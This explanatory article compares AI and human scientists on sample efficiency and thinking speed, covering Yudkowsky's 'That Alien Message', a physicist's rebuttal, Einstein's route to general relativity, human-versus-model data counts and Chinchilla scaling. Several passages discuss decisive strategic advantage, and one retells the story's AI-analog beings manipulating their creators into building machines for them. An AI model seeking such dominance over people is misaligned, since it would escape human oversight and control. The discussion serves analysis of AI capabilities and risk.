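# Sample efficiency and thinking speed: whether AI can out-research human scientists when experiments take time

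## What sample efficiency, thinking speed and decisive advantage mean

Sample efficiency describes how little evidence a learner needs to reach a given level of skill or knowledge. The term comes from machine learning but also applies to people. A child who recognises giraffes after seeing two pictures is more sample-efficient at that task than a computer program that needs two thousand.

The argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could out-research human scientists depends on two questions. The first is how much data, experience or experiment an AI system needs to learn something, compared with a person and especially with a working scientist. The second is whether thinking faster, in many copies and around the clock, would by itself give an AI a decisive advantage in fields where researchers have to wait for results from cells, animals, materials and patients. Eliezer Yudkowsky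 and Nate Soares make a broad version of the claim about speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage.

The questions are connected because evidence takes time to arrive. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist but needs just as many experiments to reach a conclusion still has to wait for each experiment. If it needed only a tenth of the experiments, it would avoid most of the waiting, even if it thought no faster than the biologist.

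### Counting samples

A sample is one unit of evidence, such as a word read, a move in a game, or one run of an experiment. For language models, the usual unit is the token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers compare two learners by setting a target and counting the samples each needs to reach it. If one chemist finds a working catalyst in 20 trials and another takes 60, the first was three times as sample-efficient on that problem.

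Learning theorists use a stricter version called sample complexity. This is the smallest number of samples a learner needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of the best available rule's. Here ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated risk of failure. The number depends on ε, δ and the problem, so a learner's sample efficiency is defined only for a given task and given tolerances.

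Sample efficiency measures how many samples a learner needs, however long it thinks about each one. Researchers who test AI systems in games sometimes use the term action efficiency, which is sample efficiency counted in actions, excluding the thinking between them. Extra thinking can still reduce the number of samples a learner needs. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, built small language models that pause at intervals to process the latest stretch of text again. On computer code unlike their training text, models that made two passes predicted as well as an ordinary model given 2.10 times as much preceding code. Models that made four passes matched an ordinary model given 2.39 times as much. Training took roughly two and four times as much computation, respectively.

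The count also depends on the learner's prior, meaning what it assumes or knows before it sees the new evidence. Some prior is unavoidable, because a learner that treats every possible pattern as equally likely has no reason to expect the next case to resemble the last, and no finite number of samples will help it.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and treats skill as the product. A developer can make a system skilled at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, but skill gained in either way doesn't show how well the system would handle something new. A fair comparison therefore has to control for both built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors, and experience. He would let a test assume only what people seem to know innately, such as that objects persist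 when out of sight and that agents pursue goals. He would exclude language, chess and anything else a person might have studied.

That standard suits a test of raw learning ability, but it fits scientists less well, because chemists, for example, are hired for what they have learned. In a comparison of who would get further in a laboratory, prior knowledge counts as part of the learner, whether it came from a person's years of study or an AI system's training.

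### How a language model learns

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models or were developed from them. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text and other data. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of these steps, the model learns grammar, facts and much of the reasoning that people have written down.

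Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and a checker scores each attempt. The checker may be an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a human or AI judge. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as a way of manufacturing data. The developer uses computing power to find good answers and then trains the model to predict them, much as it learned to predict text. The model must have some chance of producing a right answer to begin with, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Patel says this is why developers also need large numbers of worked examples from human experts.

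Both stages change the model's parameters, but in-context learning leaves them fixed. The model picks up a new task from its current input, the context, which might hold instructions, a few solved examples, the manual for an unfamiliar instrument or the results of last week's experiments. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown and colleagues (2020) told the model that to "screeg" something, an invented verb, means to swing a sword at it. GPT-3 then wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other for several minutes. The researchers conceded that the usage was a little awkward, but the model had picked up the word from a single definition.

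It is less clear how much of this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues thought that a model using a nonsense word was probably doing something new, whereas a model that translates after a few examples must have learned to translate in pretraining and then recognised what the examples called for. Most tasks lie between the two. They added that it is also unclear what people learn from scratch. This uncertainty makes it hard to count the examples a model needs, because a task that seems to need three may have needed many more during pretraining.

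### Three levels of sample efficiency

The broadest way to count a learner's data is to include everything behind its general ability. For a person, that is everything they have seen, heard, read and practised since birth. For a language model, it is all the data from pretraining and reinforcement learning. This count requires some awkward choices, such as whether to include sights and sounds as well as words, and whether to treat evolution as part of a person's data.

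A narrower measure of sample efficiency counts only the data a learner with general ability needs to pick up one new task, as when an experienced programmer learns another programming language. Patel uses a similar measure when he equates sample efficiency with the data a learner needs to become fluent and competent in a domain. He separates what it takes to add each further skill from what it takes to build the base model. Developers can teach an AI system a new skill by training it further on many examples, or a user can put a few examples in its context. The same model may therefore seem sample-efficient when it learns in context but inefficient when it is trained further.

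Sample efficiency in research needs a separate measure, which is the number of experiments it takes to settle a question, such as whether a compound slows the growth of certain tumour cells or which of several alloys holds up best at high temperature. Each run of an experiment counts as one sample, and what the investigator already knows is not counted.

A system can look sample-efficient at one of these levels and inefficient at another. Lee and colleagues describe language models as many orders of magnitude less sample-efficient than people in pretraining, and as far better when they adapt in context, though still behind people. Neither comparison determines how a model will perform in a laboratory. Suppose a model's developers had to train it on more chemistry than a hundred chemists could read in their lifetimes, but it then finds the best temperature for a new reaction in eight runs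 where an experienced chemist takes fifteen. The model had to learn from far more material than the chemist did, but it needs fewer experiments. Training also happens once, before the research begins, and benefits every copy of the model, whereas each new question requires new experiments.

### Rounds, waiting time and the two kinds of speed

Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that stops a line of cancer cells from dividing. The biologist chooses some doses, sets up the cultures and puts them in an incubator. A week later, the biologist counts the cells, thinks about the result and chooses the next doses. A round is one cycle of choosing an experiment, running it and learning from the result. The week in the incubator is waiting time, the part of a round that depends on physical processes and that faster thinking does not shorten.

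The time experiments take is a major part of Dario Amodei's account of what AI could do for science. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes that growing cells can take days or weeks with no obvious way to speed it up, and that experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last.

Researchers can often finish in fewer rounds of experiments by using more samples, or vice versa. If a biologist has 96 candidate doses and a laboratory plate with 96 wells, she can test every dose at once and have the answer in a week, using 96 samples and one round. She can also test the middle dose, discard the half of the range that the result rules out, and repeat. If the measurements are reliable, this takes at most seven samples, but also seven rounds and seven weeks. The better plan depends on whether samples or time is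 scarcer.

An AI could be faster than the biologist in two ways. It could have greater serial speed, which is how fast one mind completes steps of thought that depend on one another, like the lines of a proof. It could also run as parallel copies, which are many instances of the same AI working at the same time. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates the difference in the notes *Superintelligence 5* with an internet search for a fact. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed. Copies help when a task divides into pieces, but they must spend effort keeping each other informed.

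In the biologist's laboratory, serial speed shortens the thinking on Monday, and copies could plan work on a hundred other drugs that same morning if there were enough incubators. Neither shortens the week of growth, but better sample efficiency can reduce the number of weeks needed. Amodei accordingly lists the speed of the outside world and the need for data as separate limits. His example of a shortage of data is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but accelerators supply too few measurements to choose between them. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes powerful AI as millions of copies, each faster than a person and able to work alone or together, and acknowledges that the response time of the physical world may hold them back.

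### Decisive strategic advantage

"Decisive" has a stricter meaning in this debate than in ordinary speech. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination, which means its holder could get its way against all rivals combined. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the time and the opponents. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be harder than destruction, since the holder may have to be safe from attack both now and later.

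The example of the atomic bomb shows how demanding the definition is. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States might have had such an advantage in the bomb's first year, if it had chosen to use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry, and would probably have survived losing a few cities. Grace found the suggestion plausible but noted that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it could hardly have taken over that way.

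Bostrom also distinguished three forms of intellect far beyond the human level. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any existing system across many very general domains, so a large company would not qualify. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do work that other animals cannot. Bostrom expected that each form could eventually create the others, in which case all three could reach the same ends, though sometimes indirectly.

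Serial speed corresponds to the first of these forms and parallel copies to the collective one. Sample efficiency beyond that of any scientist fits best under quality, because it means learning more from the same experiment. The categories overlap somewhat, since a fast mind can also use its extra time to get more from the data it has. Still, "speed alone" can usefully describe an AI that has great speed and many copies but needs as many experiments as a good human scientist would. Such an AI might beat every laboratory in its field to a discovery and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because its rivals could copy the result, catch up or fight back.

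## Theory: how much a perfect reasoner could learn from a few observations

Probability theory limits what any reasoner can conclude from given evidence, so it partly determines how much more an AI could learn from each experiment than a scientist does. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that human scientists fall far short of that limit, and that a much better mind could get as far as Einstein's theory of gravity from a few frames of video.

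### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes its argument through a short story. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our measure and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record each flicker as a one or a zero, which is one bit, and after about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits.

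The bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of analysis, researchers have two main theories: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change by fixed rules. To guard against theories fitted to the data after the fact, researchers sometimes show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automata. Physicists have to revise their laws of motion after the third grid, but the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

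The senders are slow, rather dull beings who are running our universe as a simulation. Humanity spends half a billion years working out their psychology, getting onto their internet and persuading one of them to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into humanity's first machines. Three days pass for the senders in that time. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent us.

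Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein fell "a million light-years" short of using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly and watched the world through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it might guess the theory from one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

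### How many bits it takes

Suppose exactly one of N equally likely hypotheses is true. A run of k yes-or-no results can come out in at most 2^k ways, and each way can point to only one hypothesis. Any reasoner therefore needs at least log₂ N results to be sure of finding the true one, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N. A billion hypotheses need about 30 results, because 2^30 is 1.07 billion. The biologist who could find the right one of 96 doses in seven tests was already at this limit, since six tests can separate only 64 doses.

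Going from a billion hypotheses to a billion billion only doubles the minimum number of results needed, from 30 to 60, so a few observations could in principle rule out a great many hypotheses. Few real experiments are this informative, though. A result provides a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely and it contains no error. A test with a 90 per cent chance of coming out positive provides 0.47 bits on average, so it takes about 64 such tests to collect 30 bits. An evenly balanced test that gives the wrong reading 11 per cent of the time provides half a bit.

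Yudkowsky applies the limit to Einstein in *Einstein's Arrogance*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Choosing the right theory from 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence. A weaker test, which a false theory passes one time in a million, would still leave about a hundred candidates. Yudkowsky points out that having the right hunch takes evidence, though scientists usually think of evidence as something they gather to justify a hunch. When Einstein first wrote down the correct equations, he must already have had enough evidence to single them out, and it would be a strange coincidence if he had exactly enough. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it was reasonable for Einstein to be confident in his theory before anyone had tested it on an eclipse.

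An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold about 22 million. If each bit halved the number of surviving hypotheses, three frames would be far more than enough to identify any theory of physics that fits in a textbook. But Yudkowsky himself notes that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it doesn't vary with. The dispute is over how many of the 22 million bits carry information about gravity.

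### Solomonoff induction

Real hypotheses are not all equally likely, and they can't all have the same weight because there are infinitely many of them. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, is a rule for weighting them. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts observations. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the starting weight, which favors simpler hypotheses. After each observation, the reasoner multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program had given that observation. It then predicts the next observation by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

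Suppose one theory of gravity takes 1,000 bits to write as a program and another takes 1,020. The shorter one starts with odds of 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, and the longer one needs 20 bits of evidence to become equally likely. If the two theories predict the same observations, the odds stay at a million to one no matter how much data is collected.

Solomonoff later proved that a reasoner who follows this rule learns very quickly. If a program K bits long generates a sequence of yes-or-no observations, the expected squared errors in the reasoner's predictions add up to no more than about 0.35 × K, even if the sequence never ends. So in a world with simple laws, the reasoner can be badly wrong only a limited number of times. Yudkowsky has this standard in mind when he says that his successful fictional civilisation is still nowhere near the theoretical limit.

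Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation. It considers programs of every length, and there are more programs of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. Some programs run forever without producing the next prediction, and no general procedure can tell in advance which ones will. No computer can therefore carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and an AI can only approximate it by searching a tiny share of the possible programs.

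The rule also gives less guidance when data are scarce. A program's length depends on the programming language, and translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters after a billion observations but can matter a great deal after three. Newton's law of gravity looks shorter than Einstein's equations in a language that assumes flat space, but a language with curved geometry built in would narrow the gap or perhaps reverse it. A program that predicts webcam frames also has to describe a camera, a light source and an apple as well as a law of physics. The shortest program for a few frames might just describe a red patch that speeds up steadily as it moves down the screen.

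### What three frames leave out

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long reply to the passage about the apple. titotal read the passage as claiming that a superintelligence would give Newton's theory of gravity a high probability after seeing three frames, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass.

In the reply, titotal assumes that the AI can work out how the image file encodes a picture, and accepts that the first frames are extremely informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle move further across the image than points near its edge, and some markings disappear on one side as others appear on the opposite side. The AI could infer a solid, three-dimensional object from these changes. A third frame could reveal acceleration. After that, new frames quickly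 become less informative because they are so alike. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, the 21st adds almost nothing. titotal compares this to taking a picture in a dark room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a toy one.

The next difficulty is isolating the force of interest. Newton's theory says that any two masses attract each other, but if two apples fall side by side, they speed up equally and don't visibly approach each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton. The attraction between the apples is real but tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives

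F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In empty space, the apples would take just over a day to meet. titotal gives an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹², which is too small by a factor of about 13, and a time of five days. Even at the corrected acceleration, the webcam couldn't detect the motion, because each apple would move towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom in the fifteenth of a second that three ordinary video frames span. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force between the two. More video wouldn't necessarily help, because the apples also disturb the air around each other, and the AI has no independent way to separate that effect from gravity. When Henry Cavendish measured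 the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed very heavy balls, a delicate twisting balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

titotal's third objection is that many different laws would produce the same frames. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might accelerate by nature until something stops them. Even if masses do attract each other, the force might weaken with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million, which no webcam could detect. General relativity is further out of reach, since it differs from Newton's theory over a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion. titotal also reveals that neither of the pictures in the post is a photograph. Both came from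 computer graphics software whose code contained no law of gravity of either kind.

One of the weaker arguments is titotal's claim that Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, counts heavily against Newton's theory because it requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture. The camera is evidently standing on something, and a reasoner who already suspected that masses attract would have reason to wonder how big it was. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance. These considerations might move Newton's theory up the list of candidates, but they come from the reasoner's prior and the geometry of three-dimensional space, and the apple's motion adds very little to them.

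### Having a theory in mind and having evidence for it

titotal acknowledges a weaker reading of the passage, on which the AI merely invents general relativity, much as mathematicians invent geometries in 57 dimensions. The reply sets this reading aside on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could also type the equations. Still, it fits Yudkowsky's wording, since he allowed that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. It is also almost certainly true of an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight before the first observation, so relativity would be under consideration before the webcam was switched on. The frames would then leave the odds between Einstein and Newton where they started.

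Yudkowsky's own story supports this. After years of work by a planet of brilliant people, two theories of the first grid remained, and further thought did not decide between them. The second grid did, with 128 bits that arrived in about two minutes. Those bits were decisive only because people had already worked out both theories, but they still had to wait ten years for them to arrive.

Physicists were in much the same position in 1913. Einstein had a draft of general relativity, and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler rival theory. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, explains that physicists could not choose between them on the available evidence. Neither theory gave the right orbit for Mercury, and both predicted that gravity would redden light. They differed on whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight, so a good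 photograph of an eclipse could have separated them. When two theories make the same predictions about every possible observation, no evidence can separate them. Big Questions Online (2017) gives the example of bent starlight, which might mean that space is curved, or that space is flat and some undetected force bends the light. The only basis for choosing between these explanations is a preference for simplicity.

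An ideal reasoner starts with every hypothesis available, but a real one has to find them. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models fail at this, using general relativity as his test case. In his view, Einstein had too few observations of gravity to reach the theory by induction, or generalising from data, and today's language models can't propose a new kind of explanation. Yudkowsky would still call Einstein's step induction, but from known laws rather than from observations of gravity. Both accept that there were few data on gravity, but they disagree about whether ordinary learning could make that step.

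Some researchers have tried to find out by training models only on old texts, an idea that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in February 2026. Zhang (2026) describes the early results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make an Einstein-style breakthrough. Michael Hla gave a model trained on text from before 1900 the puzzling observations that led to modern physics. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, close to the idea of light quanta, but mostly it imitated the language of old physics books. Another team's model, trained on text up to 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, apparently because some of its training texts carried the wrong dates. Such models learn from far less text than the leading ones do, so their failures are weak evidence about what a stronger system could discover. In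 May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, though it combined ideas already in the literature.

### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein is Yudkowsky's best example of a person who learned a great deal from little evidence. In another essay, *Einstein's Speed*, he writes that Einstein had almost no data except an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which he used only at the end. Einstein instead looked for what the known laws of physics had in common and worked out what a law of gravity with the same character would be. In Yudkowsky's account, he did this over several years without making any mistake that would have taken more experiments to correct.

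In practice, Einstein kept working on his draft theory of gravity for two years after it failed a test against Mercury's orbit. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but Newton's theory left about 43 more unexplained. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the draft against this gap in June 1913. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The corrected answer was 18, and Einstein kept quiet about the shortfall. In November 1915 his final theory gave 43, and he then listed the 18 among his reasons for abandoning the draft.

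Weinstein adds that Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's orbit, so he had the figure in mind throughout. She also traces part of the delay to a calculation about rotation that he got wrong in 1913 and corrected in 1915. A better reasoner would have caught the error sooner, which supports Yudkowsky's view that Einstein was far from ideal. The history gives less support to the argument that Einstein's confidence was a sign of ample evidence, because in the spring of 1915 he said he was more convinced than ever of the draft theory, which was wrong. When a reader of *Einstein's Speed* pointed out the two-year detour and the failed prediction for Mercury, the reply was "Correction accepted."

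The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, had already explained it incorrectly by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. The same kind of argument, applied to the orbit of Uranus, had led him to Neptune. An article in Nautilus describes the logic behind Vulcan as impeccable. But astronomers kept failing to find the planet, and according to *When effective theories predict* (2011), most had given up on the explanation by the 1890s. Yudkowsky concedes that history remembers the people whose bold reasoning turned out right, and warns his readers not to forget those whose reasoning turned out wrong.

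*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Einstein to argue that waiting for experiments matters less than people suppose. According to the page, it took eight years to test general relativity on new data, which Frank Watson Dyson and Arthur Stanley Eddington did by photographing the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. The page argues that the delay held up no real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already shown that the theory was right. It says scientists discount facts they knew before the theory only because people are prone to hindsight bias and to fitting theories to known answers, and that a better reasoner would not need to discount them.

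The eight years must be counted from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction, because the final theory was only three and a half years old in May 1919. The earlier prediction was about 0.83 arcseconds of bending, half the value of 1.7 that he reached in 1915. Several expeditions tried to measure the effect between the two predictions, and none succeeded. Another reader of *Einstein's Speed* noted that a successful measurement would have contradicted him. Einstein corrected the figure by completing his theory, without any eclipse measurements, which is a point in favour of thinking harder. Until then, though, he had no way of knowing that the first figure was wrong.

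The website's claim about old evidence is better supported. Philosophers have long argued over whether a fact that everyone already knows can support a new theory. Weinstein describes the philosopher Clark Glymour's version of the puzzle, in which if scientists were already certain of Mercury's orbit in 1915, the rules of probability seem to imply that it could not make relativity any more likely. Bas van Fraassen answers that scientists did learn something new in 1915, namely that the theory yields the known figure. *Explanation v. Prediction*, a philosophy paper, cites the historian Stephen Brush's finding that scientists generally don't give new predictions extra weight. An ideal reasoner doesn't face the puzzle, because it assigns weights to theories before seeing any data and treats every fact alike, whatever its date.

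Old evidence still has to be collected, and in Mercury's case that took about 150 years. Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in 1859, after studying timings of Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun recorded between 1697 and 1848. He put it at 38 arcseconds a century, the figure titotal's post also gives, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to about 43 in 1882, which is less than half an arcsecond a year. To detect it, astronomers had to know the masses and orbits of the other planets well enough to subtract their effect on Mercury's orbit, which is twelve times as large.

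Much of what Einstein started from had a similar history. Newton based his law of gravity partly on Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler derived from about twenty years of observations by Tycho Brahe. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity grew out of equations that summarized decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism. The book's website compares Einstein with Brahe, Kepler and Newton to show how much a brilliant person can deduce from limited observations, but Einstein needed so few new observations partly because he could build on theirs.

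An AI trained on the scientific literature starts with all of this and more, and titotal accepts that no real system would have as little data as the one with the webcam. How much that helps depends on whether anyone has already made the relevant measurements. An astronomer in 1700 with a mind a thousand times faster than Einstein's might have thought of curved space, but would still have needed decades of observations to test the idea against Mercury's orbit.

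## Counting the data: a human lifetime against a training run

An AI system that starts with the scientific literature has taken in far more of it than any scientist could read. Dwarkesh Patel treats this as evidence of a weakness. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which appeared in June 2026, he estimates how much language a person meets before adulthood and compares it with the text that goes into a leading model. He assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, the total is

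2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Patel rounds this to 200 million and says the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens would be about 100,000 times a person's total, and 200 trillion would be a million times. His summary, "close to a million fold", therefore describes the top of the range. Converting a person's words to tokens would raise the human figure by about a third, which makes little difference at this scale.

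Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate a smaller gap. They write that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. Their estimate dates from 2023, when developers trained models on less text.

These ratios compare what people and models take in, but sample efficiency also depends on what they learn from it. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming that no single adult could answer, yet it makes mistakes that a child would not. Nobody knows how many of the 20 trillion tokens a model would need to acquire only the general knowledge of an 18-year-old.

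Patel finds a similar gap in physical skills, where the goal is easier to hold fixed. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience as training data, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars. A person can also learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control. Robotics developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations from people operating robots this way, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended work.

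### Evolution and the senses

Some people regard evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the results of that much learning. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each come to only 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point. A model with five trillion parameters, his rough figure for the leading ones, takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, some 13,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, too few to list their strengths. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, while the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within each lifetime.

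The genome is still large enough to hold a strong prior. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so 210 million words amount to a little over a billion bits, and the genome can hold 6 billion. Only part of the genome affects the brain, but under Solomonoff's rule, each bit by which a prior favors the right hypothesis reduces the evidence needed by one bit. A few hundred million well-chosen bits could therefore greatly reduce how much speech a child needs to hear. Evolution may explain some of the gap, even though it stored no memories in the genome.

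Children also learn from much more than words. Patel accepts that including the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would narrow the gap to between a hundred and ten thousand times. Samuel Knoche's estimate of sensory data is far larger. In a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong criticising comparisons of this kind, he uses measurements on guinea pig retinas to estimate that a person's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. By the age of 12 this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

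The two estimates differ because there is no agreed way to count what the eyes take in. A hundred billion tokens spread over childhood would be about 260 per waking second, or roughly a thousand bits using Knoche's figure of four bits per text token. The retina sends thousands of times more, but much of it is repetition, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Knoche acknowledges that his figure still includes redundancy over longer periods.

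People who lack a sense provide evidence that doesn't depend on this count. Patel says people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and deaf people who learn only through signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gave Knoche a similar answer. By his recollection, vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data that reaches the brain, yet blind and deafblind people are about as capable as others where the missing sense isn't directly relevant. He added that a comparison with sighted people should also count the images in models' training data. The independent writer Gwern Branwen is more cautious in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason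 about new problems.

This is good evidence that the amount of visual data does not explain human intelligence. How children get their data may still matter, since a blind child also handles objects, moves around and asks questions. Branwen notes that choosing what to learn about could in theory account for the entire gap, but doubts that it does, because the things children choose to explore don't look especially informative.

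### The size of the brain

Patel argues that size could close only a small part of the data gap between the brain and AI models. Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain might need less data because it is bigger. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is 20 times the size of a model with five trillion parameters. Patel bases the argument on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data.

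Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they then built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The researchers estimated A, B, E, α and β from their results.

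Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the model's size must halve its data. The best split is the point at which a one per cent increase in size would reduce the loss by as much as a one per cent increase in data. In symbols,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it sees only D′ tokens, it reaches the same loss when

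B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The saving depends only on α and β. The 2022 values give a factor of 8.5, close to Patel's figure of about ten. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the software behind the 2022 estimates had stopped before reaching the best fit, and its corrected values give 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, and its values also give 7.1.

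Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show in *Skaling* that the formula makes its largest errors when a model is very large or very small for its data, because it treats size and data as independent. They link the two by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k. The derivation still holds, since both sides of each comparison are raised to the same power, and their two main sets of training runs give savings of 7.7 and 2.7.

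| Fit | α | β | Data saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, published runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

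A model only 20 times larger, which is Patel's figure for the brain, would save less data. With the corrected 2024 values, it would need about a quarter of the data.

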